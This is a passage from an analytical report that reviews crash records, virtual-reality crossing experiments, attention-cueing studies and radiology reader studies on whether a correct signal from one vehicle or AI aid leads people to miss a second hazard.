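In January, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the child had got out of a queued car and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was traveling at 17 miles per hour. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that the injuries were minor and that, according to preliminary police information, the child was outside the crosswalk. Stopped vehicles blocked the view, but there is no indication that any driver had stopped to let the child cross, so the crash is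 closer to a "Dart/Dash" crash.

A fatal crash in Dallas comes closer in that it involved a slowing driverless taxi and a second vehicle that didn't slow enough. The trade newsletter EVwire reports that a Waymo began to slow because a pedestrian might enter its lane. An SUV going about 35 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone then struck the pedestrian from behind and threw him into the Waymo's lane. But he had not yet reached that lane when he was hit, and nothing in EVwire's account suggests that he stepped out because the Waymo was slowing.

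Two crashes in San Francisco fit the first half of the pattern. In February, a Waymo in the right lane stopped for a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk and was then in a collision with the car behind it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-14007* (2026), a record from the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14266* (2026) describes a March collision between a passenger car and a Waymo that had stopped for someone walking in a narrow street. Neither record lists any injuries. If the driver behind the Waymo in February had been in the next lane and failed to stop, the pedestrian might have been hit instead.

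A Waymo also narrowly avoided a toddler in a San Francisco crosswalk. The summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) mentions no other vehicle that had stopped.

These cases are too few to show that multiple-threat collisions involving driverless taxis don't happen. Records about the taxis may also miss such collisions. If a taxi stops and a car in the next lane hits the pedestrian, the report may mention the taxi only as a parked or waiting vehicle, if at all, because it didn't touch anyone.

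### What the victim was attending to

Crash reports record the vehicles' positions reasonably well, which allowed Zegeer and colleagues to classify 33 crashes as multiple-threat collisions. They are much worse at explaining what the pedestrian was doing. Zegeer and colleagues note that police officers probably rely heavily on the driver's account, for instance that the pedestrian "came out of nowhere", especially when the pedestrian is unconscious and there are no other witnesses. The report would be much the same whether the pedestrian couldn't see the second car, was watching the first driver wave, or thought the wave covered both lanes.

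Roadside observers can see whether pedestrians turn their heads, but not what they believe. Zegeer and colleagues acknowledge this limit for pedestrians' awareness and their expectation that drivers will stop, and they suggest giving people questionnaires at the crossing. In *Driver/Pedestrian Understanding and Behavior at Marked and Unmarked Crosswalks* (2007), Ragland and Mitman report that both pedestrians and drivers lacked accurate knowledge of who has the right of way. But misunderstanding the law is different from misunderstanding what a particular driver's stop means, and someone who knows the law can still forget to look.

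The most useful roadside study would compare how often pedestrians look into the next lane when they have just seen a driver stop for them and when they haven't, at the same crossing. Knoblauch's observers came close to collecting this data. Their forms had a code for looking in each lane and another for a driver who yielded, but the published results break down the looking figures only by whether a vehicle was approaching.

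## Virtual-reality experiments with vehicles that signal to pedestrians

In a simulator, researchers can safely test the same person at the same curb with and without a reassuring signal, a comparison that the roadside studies lack. Many of these experiments use automated vehicles with external displays, because researchers can add or remove a display without changing how the car moves.

The displays show two kinds of message. Egocentric messages, such as "Walk" or "Stop", tell the pedestrian what to do. Allocentric messages, such as "Braking" or "Driving", describe what the vehicle is doing. Either kind can be true of one lane and useless for the next, but "Braking" clearly refers to one car, whereas the pedestrian has to work out how far across the road "Walk" applies.

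### False messages from a single car

Several experiments have tested what people do when a display is wrong. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people cross a one-lane street 50 times in a room-sized simulator. In each trial, an automated car came around a blind corner at 30 miles per hour. It stopped for the pedestrian in two-thirds of the ordinary trials, and in most of those a pulsing white light showed that it was yielding. For the first 36 trials, the light came on only when the car was going to stop. In the 37th, the light came on and the car drove past at full speed.

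About 35 percent of the participants were on the road at that moment, excluding seven people who had often walked out in front of cars that weren't stopping. The participants had seen the light 18 times and it had been right every time, so some trust was reasonable. But the car was in plain view and wasn't slowing down. Those who walked out had set off as soon as the light came on.

Trust in the car fell sharply after the failure and largely recovered on the next trial. A second failure came 13 trials after the first. For some participants, the light normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others, one second after. Nobody in the early-light group walked out at the second failure, but some in the late-light group did. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that the early-light group had learned to wait and see whether the car was slowing.

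A smaller study, *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), had a different result. It gave 18 people 12 crossings each and showed nine of them one wrong display. All nine waited. But only about half of them saw the dangerous error, a green walking figure on a car that didn't stop, while the others saw a yellow hand on a car that did stop. Even if 35 percent of people would normally walk out, a group of four or five would all wait 12 to 18 percent of the time, so the two studies don't really conflict.

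A car may slow down for something other than the person at the curb. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested this with cars that either yielded to the pedestrian or slowed to join a queue at a red light farther on. Some cars flashed their headlights as they began to slow, which British drivers commonly understand as an offer to let someone go. Others showed an unfamiliar pulsing cyan light or no signal at all. The researchers didn't explain either signal.

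The analysis covered 29 people, each of whom met the queueing car six times with each type of display. They had 11 collisions with the car that flashed its headlights, 1 with the car that showed the cyan light and 2 with the car that had no display. The headlights produced significantly more collisions than either alternative, but five people accounted for all 14 collisions.

The headlight signal was false if it meant that the car would wait, but accurate if it meant only that the car was slowing. In the second case, the pedestrians read too much into it. The unfamiliar light did little harm, probably because it had no established meaning for them.

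In all three experiments the danger came from the car that gave the signal, so a pedestrian who kept watching that car would have been safe. In a multiple-threat collision, the pedestrian needs to look past the first car to see another one approaching.

### A true signal in one of two lanes

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied crossings where the danger came from the lane next to a yielding car. (An eHMI, or external human-machine interface, is a display on the outside of a vehicle.) Forty-five people wore eye-tracking headsets and crossed a virtual four-lane street when they thought it was safe. Automated cars approached in the two nearest lanes at about 9 miles per hour, four seconds apart. In every trial, cars yielded in one of those lanes but not in the other.

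The cars in each of the two lanes had no display, an egocentric message or an allocentric message, which made nine combinations. The egocentric message was "Walk" on a yielding car and "Stop" on a car that kept going, and the allocentric message was "Braking" or "Driving", so each message was correct for its own lane. Each participant saw every combination twice, once with the near lane yielding and once with the far lane yielding, making 18 trials.

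In some trials, traffic in the near lane yielded but traffic in the far lane did not, a situation similar to a multiple-threat collision. Ye and colleagues classified people in these trials as misled if they both looked only briefly at the cars in the far lane and waited only briefly before stepping into it. They based the cut-offs for "briefly" on trials in which the near car had no display. They calculated the usual range of looking and waiting times there, removed extreme values and recalculated the range from what was left.

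This table shows the share of people they classified as misled about the far lane:

| Message on the yielding near car | No display on the far car | Far car shows "Driving" | Far car shows "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | 42.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| "Braking" | 15.6% | 28.9% | 31.1% |

When only the near car had a display, 19 of the 45 people were counted as misled by "Walk" and 7 by "Braking", a statistically significant difference. Both messages appeared as text in the same color on a yielding car, and neither gave any information about the far lane. The near car's body blocked the same view in both cases, so it can't explain the difference either.

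The 42.2 percent figure is harder to interpret on its own. It is based on what pedestrians did, not what they believed, so a skilled pedestrian who spotted a gap in the far lane at a glance and crossed could count as misled. Ye and colleagues don't give the cut-offs in seconds. They also don't report how many people would have counted as misled when the near car had no display, so we can't tell how much of the 42.2 percent was due to "Walk".

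The cut-offs also make the table's columns harder to compare. Some of the trials used to set them had a display on the far car, and people tend to look longer at a car with a display. An ordinary look at a far car without a display was therefore more likely to count as brief. Some of the people in the first column may have looked at the far car for as long as they would look at any car without a display. This doesn't affect the comparison between "Walk" and "Braking" within that column.

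When the near car showed "Walk", the misled share fell from 42.2 to 4.4 percent if the far car also had a display. The cut-offs alone probably don't explain so large a drop. Ye and colleagues suggest that people depend less on one car's message when the other car has one too. But when the near car showed "Braking", the misled share rose with a display on the far car. That increase wasn't statistically significant and may be chance, but it doesn't support their explanation.

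### Near misses in the far lane

Looking only briefly matters only if it makes crossing more dangerous. Ye and colleagues counted a serious conflict whenever a car reached a spot less than 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian had left it. They then used regression to estimate how the odds of such a conflict changed with the displays, the pedestrians' behavior and their questionnaire answers.

Being misled by the near car had a coefficient of 0.877 for serious conflicts in the far lane, which in this kind of model multiplies the odds by e^0.877, or about 2.4. If 20 percent of crossings by pedestrians who weren't misled involved a serious conflict, about 38 percent of otherwise similar crossings by misled pedestrians would.

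This links short looking and waiting times to danger but doesn't show that the display caused the danger. People who hurry into a lane of moving traffic are likely to have more near misses, whatever made them hurry. The simplest test would compare serious conflicts in the far lane with and without a display on the near car, but Ye and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their model includes the near car's display, and its coefficients for far-lane conflicts are small and not statistically significant. But the model also controls for whether people were misled, so these coefficients leave out much of the harm a display might do by misleading them.

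### Captured gaze or a shorter search

The eye-tracking data can show whether the near car's display drew people's eyes away from the far lane. This table compares trials in which the far car had no display. The last column is the far lane's share of the time people spent looking at cars before they left the curb.

| Display on the near car | Average wait before crossing | Far lane's share of looking |
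|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds | 17.0% |
| Allocentric | 8.9 seconds | 19.0% |
| Egocentric | 7.6 seconds | 17.9% |

With the display, people set off three to four seconds sooner, but the share of their gaze that went to the far lane hardly changed. That share should have fallen if the display had captured their gaze. They seem to have looked at the lanes in much the same proportions as before and stopped looking earlier.

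According to the regression model, an egocentric display on the near car cut the time people spent looking at near-lane cars by about 36 percent. The far lane's share of looking time stayed about the same, so people must also have spent roughly a third less time looking at the far lane. By the same rough calculation, an allocentric display cut the time spent looking at the far lane by about a quarter.

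These figures are more consistent with pedestrians ending their search early than with the display capturing their gaze, but they aren't conclusive. The averages appear to combine trials in which the car in the near lane yielded with trials in which it didn't. Ye and colleagues list 45 people per row, but their test statistics imply 90 crossings per row, two from each person. So in half of the crossings with a display, the near car was showing "Stop" or "Driving". If "Walk" drew people's eyes away from the far lane and "Stop" drew them back, the average would hide both effects.

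The gaze data also can't rule out inattentional blindness, because the researchers didn't ask people what they had seen. The difference between the two messages is better evidence against distraction. Again with no display on the far car, people spent a smaller share of the time they looked at the near car on its display when the message was egocentric ("Walk", 14 percent) than when it was allocentric ("Braking", 19 percent). Yet "Walk" misled more people. If the display did harm by holding people's attention, "Braking" should have misled more.

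So the meaning of the message probably mattered. People may have taken "Walk" as permission to cross the whole street, or they may have stopped looking early because the instruction was clear, even though they knew it applied to only one lane. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought the message covered, so the results fit either explanation.

Participants also rated egocentric messages as more useful and satisfying than allocentric ones. This suggests that a manufacturer that chose its displays based on pedestrians' preferences would choose the riskier kind.

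### A signal from the far lane

In the other half of the trials, the car in the far lane yielded and the car in the near lane didn't. A pedestrian who trusted the far car's message could walk in front of the near car. Ye and colleagues used the same approach to classify people as misled, this time based on how long they looked at the near lane and how long they waited before leaving the curb.

| Display on the near car, which isn't yielding | Misled when the far car shows "Walk" | Misled when the far car shows "Braking" |
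|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 11.1% |
| "Driving" | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| "Stop" | 46.7% | 11.1% |

More than half of the participants counted as misled when the only display was "Walk" on the far car. A blocked view probably doesn't explain this, because nothing stood between the pedestrian and the near lane. Being misled was associated with about 5.3 times the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane (coefficient 1.668).

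Displays on the far car did draw people's gaze. When the near car had no display, the share of looking directed at the far lane rose from 17 percent to 27 percent with an egocentric message on the far car and to 34 percent with an allocentric one. People who looked more at the far lane also had more serious conflicts in the near lane, so diverted gaze may contribute to the harm when the signal comes from farther away. But the egocentric message again drew less looking than the allocentric one and misled many more people.

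The bottom row is puzzling because 46.7 percent of participants counted as misled by "Walk" on the far car even though the near car showed "Stop". When the near car showed "Driving", only 8.9 percent did. This may be because "Stop" and "Walk" are contradictory orders to the same person, while "Driving" makes clear that the near car won't wait. The paper's text attributes the 46.7 percent to trials with an *allocentric* message on the near car, but its table and regression model both indicate an egocentric message.

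### How far the two-lane results apply

All 45 participants were between 20 and 28 years old, and 41 were postgraduates. The sample therefore leaves out the children and older adults who matter most in discussions of crosswalk safety. Ye and colleagues also report that people with a professional background in transportation had more serious conflicts in the near lane. But one of their tables lists 78 percent of the participants as transportation researchers or practitioners, and another lists 22 percent. If the coding was reversed, the people without that background had the more serious conflicts.

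The instructions may have made participants rely on the displays more than they would on a street. The researchers told them to pay attention to information shown on the vehicles. This information might describe what the car was doing or give guidance about crossing. Participants were supposed to interpret the messages in context, but the instruction to pay attention gave them good reason to think the displays mattered.

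The practice trials may have had a bigger effect. They had traffic in only one lane, and every car had a display, so a "Walk" message from the yielding car covered all the traffic. Participants may have learned to assume this and carried the habit into the two-lane trials.

Participants could have learned the opposite lesson from the main trials. Exactly one lane yielded every time, so whenever the near lane yielded, the far lane kept moving. Anyone who worked this out over 18 trials would have become more careful about the far lane after seeing "Walk". The results would then underestimate the effect on people who hadn't learned the pattern. The published figures don't show whether the practice trials or the main trials had more influence.

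### Green crosswalks and collisions

Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded collisions with virtual cars. Each of the 32 participants walked across a two-lane road nine times, for 288 trials in total. In every trial, an automated car in the near lane stopped for them. In the far lane, an automated car yielded, a human-driven car yielded, or no car yielded.

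Traffic in the far lane came from the opposite direction, so the stopped car didn't hide it, as a stopped vehicle does in a typical multiple-threat collision. The experiment is therefore less like that collision, but it isolates the signal's effect better, because participants who missed the second car could have seen it by looking the other way.

The participants experienced three kinds of traffic. In one, the cars had no displays. In another, each automated car projected a green crosswalk onto the road when it stopped, regardless of traffic in the other lane. In the third, the displays were interconnected and used information about other vehicles, so a stopped car projected a red crosswalk while the other lane was unsafe and turned it green once both lanes were safe.

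All 29 collisions happened in the far lane:

| Traffic in the far lane | No displays | Separate displays | Interconnected displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car yields | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Human-driven car yields | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody yields | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| All trials | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The differences between the totals for the three conditions weren't statistically significant. With only 96 crossings per condition, even a doubling of the collision rate would probably not have been significant, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether displays cause collisions.

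The third row is the most relevant to multiple-threat collisions because the near car stops and the traffic in the far lane doesn't. In that row, the number of collisions was almost the same with and without displays. The extra collisions with displays came from a different row, in which a human-driven car in the far lane yielded, and that row had only eight collisions in total.

In interviews after the collisions, participants attributed 13 of the 29 to misjudging distance or time, which Tran and colleagues partly blame on the limits of virtual reality. Participants attributed another 10 to their expectations of the vehicles, particularly a belief that automated cars would always stop or slow down for them. Three collisions came from a habit of not rushing or a willingness to take risks, and the remaining three came from misreading a display.

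All three misreadings involved separate displays, and in each case the person thought the green crosswalk meant that the whole street was safe. One of them didn't check the other direction. Another had read about interconnected displays before the experiment and assumed that these cars were communicating too. Three people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they explained in their own words what they thought the signal covered, and the two-lane eye-tracking study has no such explanations. Since they gave their explanations after a collision, they may partly have been trying to make the mistake sound sensible.

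Five other participants recognized that the green crosswalk applied only to the first lane because it covered only half of the road. One asked about "the other half" of the street. On average, participants took more than five seconds to cross the first lane, which was 11.5 feet wide. Crossing it at a normal walking speed would take a little over three seconds, so many people probably slowed down or paused before entering the second lane.

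The green crosswalk got people moving sooner. With separate displays, they started to cross an average of 10.5 seconds after the near car began to slow, compared with 12.8 seconds without displays. Ye and colleagues also observed shorter waits. Participants felt safer with displays, whether separate or interconnected, but had no fewer collisions, so feeling safe is a poor measure of whether a display works.

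### Displays that cover both lanes

Interconnected displays are meant to fix the problem of scope directly. The color of the stopped car's crosswalk depends on traffic in the far lane, so the pedestrian no longer has to guess about that lane. None of the 12 collisions in this condition came from misreading the display, compared with 3 of the 10 with separate displays. That is encouraging, but the condition still had the most collisions.

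One likely reason is that red was hard to interpret, because a crosswalk means people may cross but a red light means they should not. Some participants took it as a warning to be careful, some refused to cross and others went ahead as usual. One said, "I crossed even though the light was red." The crosswalk also stayed red whenever nobody in the far lane yielded, even if the gaps between cars were long enough to cross safely. People who noticed such gaps had reason to treat red as overcautious, much as false alarms lead people to disregard an alarm.

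Tran and colleagues had explained the interconnected displays to half of the participants a few days earlier and checked that they understood. The informed half had 13 of the 29 collisions and the other half had 16. The two groups' ratings of safety, workload and trust in the different displays didn't differ reliably either. But the informed participants rated the vehicles as less predictable and understandable overall, perhaps because they knew more about what could go wrong.

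As Tran and colleagues describe it, an earlier study of spoken messages from interconnected vehicles, by Colley and colleagues, suggests that people may hesitate to trust one vehicle's message about several vehicles because they are used to treating each vehicle as independent. The three people who trusted the green crosswalk too far made the opposite mistake. Pedestrians need to believe that a display covers both lanes when it does, and to understand when it covers only one. If cars with both kinds of display are on the road, pedestrians also need to tell the cars apart.

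### Reports from other studies

A study of mixed traffic by Mahadevan and colleagues comes close to describing diverted attention. According to Tran and colleagues, some participants saw a positive signal from an automated vehicle and then failed to notice other dangers, such as distracted drivers in adjacent lanes. Eleven of the 12 participants said that vehicles without displays made them more vigilant.

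Those remarks support the idea that a display can make people less careful. But people's descriptions of their own vigilance are weak evidence of what they looked at, and 12 people is a small group. It also isn't clear from the description whether the people who missed the distracted drivers would have noticed them without the signal, since distracted drivers are hard to spot anyway.

Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues (2023), in *Allusion 2*, found a different result with real cars. They tested pedestrians' crossing decisions on a Virginia Tech test road, using two vehicles made to look automated, with light bars that showed whether they were driving or yielding. The scenarios included vehicles crossing the pedestrian's path at an intersection and in the middle of a block. Neither the presence nor the design of the light bars affected people's willingness to cross.

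Participants found it hard to concentrate on the displays when they had to attend to two vehicles. They usually watched the vehicle that was nearest and posed the greatest threat to their path. This finding, from a setting with real vehicles, counts against the idea that any display automatically captures a pedestrian's attention. But watching the nearest vehicle doesn't fully protect pedestrians, because in a multiple-threat collision the danger comes from another vehicle.

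The type of display may explain the difference from the virtual-reality results better than the realism of the setting does. Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues used light bars, whose meaning participants had to learn. Lee and colleagues found that, even in virtual reality, familiar headlights affected crossing but an unfamiliar light had little effect. The largest effects in the two-lane eye-tracking study came from the word "Walk", which needs no learning. The Virginia Tech result is therefore good evidence that people can ignore an abstract light on a real road, but it doesn't show that they would ignore an instruction to cross.

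## Attention-cueing experiments and medical image reading

In some experiments, people view a simulated landscape or a medical scan with every item in plain sight, so a blocked view can't explain why they miss something. A display points to one item, and researchers test whether people miss a second item more often with the pointer than without it.

### The tank and the nuclear device

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this for the US Army. Sixteen people, half of them military personnel, sat in a room-sized simulator and searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. They wore glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display, which adds symbols to the wearer's view. On some trials an arrow pointed toward the target and changed to a different symbol once the target came into view. The arrow appeared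 for every tank, half of the land mines and none of the soldiers.

About one trial in ten also contained a nuclear device. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, and the researchers gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets. It always appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, but no arrow ever pointed to it. The arrows were true signals with a narrow scope, because they always showed the tank's location correctly but gave no information about the device.

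Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the device in 72 percent of the trials where it appeared with a soldier, but in only 53 percent of those where it appeared with a tank and its arrow (p = 0.002), even though the arrow directed them close to the device.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the arrow drew attention away from the device. But participants could report only one object per trial, and the display then went dark, so anyone who reported the tank first could no longer find the device. Because the arrow helped people find the tank sooner, it left them less time to find the device. The one-report rule alone would therefore have lowered detection of the device, even if the arrow had no effect on attention. When participants reported the device on tank trials, they were slightly faster than when they reported a tank, which fits the idea that they reported whichever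 object they found first.

Participants could have checked for a device before reporting the tank, and their instructions gave them good reason to, but they often didn't. This resembles the café owner closing the contract once she has her answer about payment. The experiment can't show whether participants would have kept looking if the display had stayed on.

Another weakness of the comparison is that tanks may be easier to spot than soldiers even without an arrow, and the experiment never showed a tank without one. Land mines appeared both with and without an arrow, so they would have allowed a fairer comparison, but the device never appeared alongside a mine.

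### Smaller effects in later experiments

The arrows in that experiment were always right, so participants had good reason to follow them. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, varied the reliability of the cues given to 16 military personnel who were looking for camouflaged targets. According to Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a 2001 article by the same pair found that unreliable cues made people less likely to overlook the important target that had no cue, though people also accepted a wrongly marked object as the target 40 percent of the time.

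The first of those results resembles what Dixon and colleagues found with the gauge, where people who knew the aid missed faults kept checking for themselves. If people watch for other dangers partly because they don't trust the machine, then builders who make it more accurate could leave them more exposed to dangers it isn't designed to detect.

Warden ran three further experiments, one on a very wide monitor, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in which people moved through a virtual landscape. Participants searched for a routine object, such as a particular rock or piece of metal, and for a rarer, more important one, an improvised bomb. Cues marked the routine object on some trials, but they never marked the bomb.

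In the combined data from about 120 people, participants missed the bomb slightly more often when the routine object had a cue, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14; the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more). Warden points out that the bomb appeared on few trials, which limited the experiments' power to detect an effect and is a fair reason not to conclude that the effect is zero. The interval does make an increase as large as the 19 points in the tank experiment look unlikely for these tasks, though the combined data include trials with unreliable cues, which may have kept the effect small.

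In the virtual landscape, the cues reduced misses of the routine object by about 33 percentage points. Misses of the bomb rose by about 7 points, though that increase could easily be chance. Taking both estimates at face value, the cues would do more harm than good in scenes containing both objects only if missing the bomb was at least five times as bad as missing the routine object. Missing a bomb is obviously that much worse than missing a rock, but missing one clause in a supply contract might not be that much worse than missing another.

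Wrong cues had a much clearer effect. In an earlier experiment, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects (*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*). The cue that helped them most when it was right was also the one they followed most blindly when it was wrong. Following a wrong cue is a commission error, so this result is not evidence about whether a correct cue makes people miss something else.

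### Missing a gorilla without any help from a machine

A narrow task can make people miss things even when no machine is involved. Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, in five CT scans. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2017) reports that the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan, where it faded in and out over five images.

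Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83 percent) didn't report the gorilla. Those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. This is a good example of inattentional blindness. The gorilla was dark, while the nodules the radiologists were looking for were bright, which also helps explain the result.

These radiologists had no AI system, so their miss rate is the baseline for judging one. If another 24 radiologists did the same task with software that marked nodules, and all 24 missed the gorilla, the difference between 20 misses and 24 wouldn't be statistically significant (p = 0.11). That result wouldn't be enough to blame the software. When most people already miss something, AI can't raise the miss rate much. A better test would use a finding that roughly half of readers notice without AI.

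Radiologists might be better at noticing an unexpected finding that matters to a patient than an irrelevant one such as a gorilla. Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Invisible Breast Cancer*. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across, and 66 percent missed the mass. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3 percent missed it.

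Changing the task had a far bigger effect than the arrow did in the tank experiment. This suggests that AI could do harm even if all its marks are correct. If software that reports nodules leads a radiologist to search only for nodules, the radiologist may miss more of the other findings, as the first group did. The same software may do little harm if the radiologist still looks for anything abnormal. Researchers could test this by giving some readers the narrow task and others the broad one, with and without the software.

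People given a broad task can still miss hazards. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Ten percent didn't report a child running toward the road, and more than half missed an adult or a child standing near it. They had no machine to reassure them, but they also had very little time.

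*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists train to detect incidental findings, which are possibly important findings other than the main target of the search, and that hospitals generally expect them to report these. A radiologist who uses nodule software is therefore still responsible for reporting a broken rib on the same image. This makes radiology a stricter test than the café contract, because the café owner had no training in looking for indemnities.

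### When the first finding ends the search

Radiologists can also stop searching an image too soon after finding something themselves, an error they call satisfaction of search. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others, and that this need not involve inattentional blindness.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a mass there, which turned out to be cancer. A later CT scan revealed a second cancer in her left breast, and when doctors went back to the mammogram, they found a sign of it that they had overlooked.

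An AI mark might also cause satisfaction of search, since it gives the reader a first finding. But finding a cancer is alarming, so reassurance can't explain why the reader then misses another abnormality. A mark and a "no findings" report both answer the question the reader started with, so both could cause satisfaction of search if it works mainly by settling that question.

### What happens to targets the software doesn't mark

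Older research on computer-aided detection directly examined targets that the aid had not marked. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they looked for faint targets in noisy images. Some had a simulated aid that marked 75 percent of the targets and 10 percent of the distractors.

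In the first of two experiments, the aid marked where a target might be. People who had the aid did better overall but missed unmarked targets more often than people without it missed equivalent ones. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an object was, and the aid neither improved overall performance nor caused a significant loss on unmarked targets.

In both experiments, people with the aid looked at a smaller part of the image. Similarly, in one crossing experiment, pedestrians spent less time looking at the far lane when the near car had a display. The aid's effect is easier to explain as a shortened search than as inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they look straight at, as they did with the gorilla. The second experiment shows that a smaller search doesn't always lead to more misses, so researchers need to measure both.

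In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that participants, none of them medical specialists, missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare than when they were common. Correct marks from the software helped participants find cancers, but when it failed to mark a cancer, they were more likely to miss it than if they had no software.

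Cancer is rare among women who are screened. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a Swedish trial in which standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. If that were the true rate, and software marked 90 percent of cancers and 5 percent of healthy mammograms, about 94,600 of every 100,000 mammograms would have no mark, and 50 of those would be from women with cancer. A radiologist would read almost 1,900 unmarked mammograms for every cancer among them.

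A quick look for cancer would then be enough for almost every unmarked mammogram, and a reader could reasonably become less suspicious about cancer. But the missing mark is no reason to look less carefully for an unrelated condition, just as the answer about payment was no reason to ignore the indemnity.

The experiments by Drew and Kunar provide good evidence that people search less carefully for what a machine is already looking for. Their unmarked targets were the same kind as their marked ones, so the software had missed something within its scope. A less careful search plausibly misses unrelated conditions too, particularly if people look at less of the image, but neither experiment tested that.

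### Wrong suggestions about the right question

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports the most striking figures on AI and mammograms, though it bears even less directly on the question. In the study, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions but were still right less than half the time.

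The harm came from radiologists following a wrong answer to the question they were already considering, as if the café owner's assistant had told her thirty days when the contract allowed ten. The study didn't test whether a correct rating made radiologists overlook something else, so even a fall of 60 percentage points can't be used to estimate that effect.

The fall is also measured from the readers' scores with right suggestions, some of which may have been higher than they would have been without help. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60 percent of the mammograms correctly without help, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

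Studies in which AI misses a cancer are slightly more relevant to this report's question, because the reader gets false reassurance and no suggestion to follow. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist on a busy day who sees no AI marks on a mammogram, signs it off quickly and misses a small mass. Karraz and Shahin call this "AI omission trust". The example is hypothetical, and the mass is something the software should have found.

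### Reader studies with current AI

Current systems are much better than the computer-aided detection systems of 2012, so the older results may not apply to them. Gommers and colleagues tested a recent one in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025). Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

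The radiologists distinguished breasts with cancer from healthy ones more accurately with AI. They also looked at a smaller part of the breast and spent longer on the areas that contained cancer, while their total reading time hardly changed. This seems a sensible way to look for cancer, but it could make radiologists more likely to miss things the AI doesn't report, such as calcified arteries, which may be a sign of heart disease. The study scored only cancer, so it can't show whether this happened.

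Half of the women in that study had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in screening. Readers who expect cancer in half of the cases have good reason to stay alert when the AI finds nothing. Kunar and colleagues' results suggest that readers may be less careful in ordinary screening, so the study may overstate how safe AI support is there. It could also understate it, since readers who know they are in an experiment with eye trackers may not behave as they would on a normal working day.

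According to Sánchez's October 2026 review, randomized trials show that AI helps clinicians detect more of what it is designed to detect. The evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies, in which clinicians' accuracy fell when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer. Sánchez considers that evidence too limited to establish how large or lasting the harm is.

The review covers four kinds of harm: automation bias, loss of skill, undetected AI failures, and unequal performance across groups of patients. It doesn't include cases where a clinician misses one problem because of a correct AI result about another. None of the nine main studies, as Sánchez describes them, scored findings that the AI wasn't built to detect. Sánchez alone chose the studies and didn't aim for a complete list, so such a study may exist. Still, the gap suggests that clinical AI researchers rarely treat this kind of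 miss as a separate question.

### Could AI make readers notice more?

AI can catch things that people overlook. Chotai and colleagues describe a mammogram of a 44-year-old woman that a radiologist read as normal on a particularly busy day. Software later marked an area in the right breast and gave it a 38 percent chance of being malignant. Further tests found an aggressive cancer. A single case chosen for teaching can't show how often this happens, but the trials Sánchez reviews leave little doubt that it happens regularly.

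In *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, Burti, Zotti and Banzato (2024) expect AI to help with the errors that human readers are prone to in veterinary imaging, because it scans all parts of the image equally and has no information about why the vet ordered it.

That is an advantage, but software can scan the whole image without looking for every kind of abnormality. Burti and colleagues acknowledge that the available veterinary systems detect only specific findings. Such thorough scanning could even add to the problem if a reader hears that the software "checked the whole image" and assumes it looked for everything.

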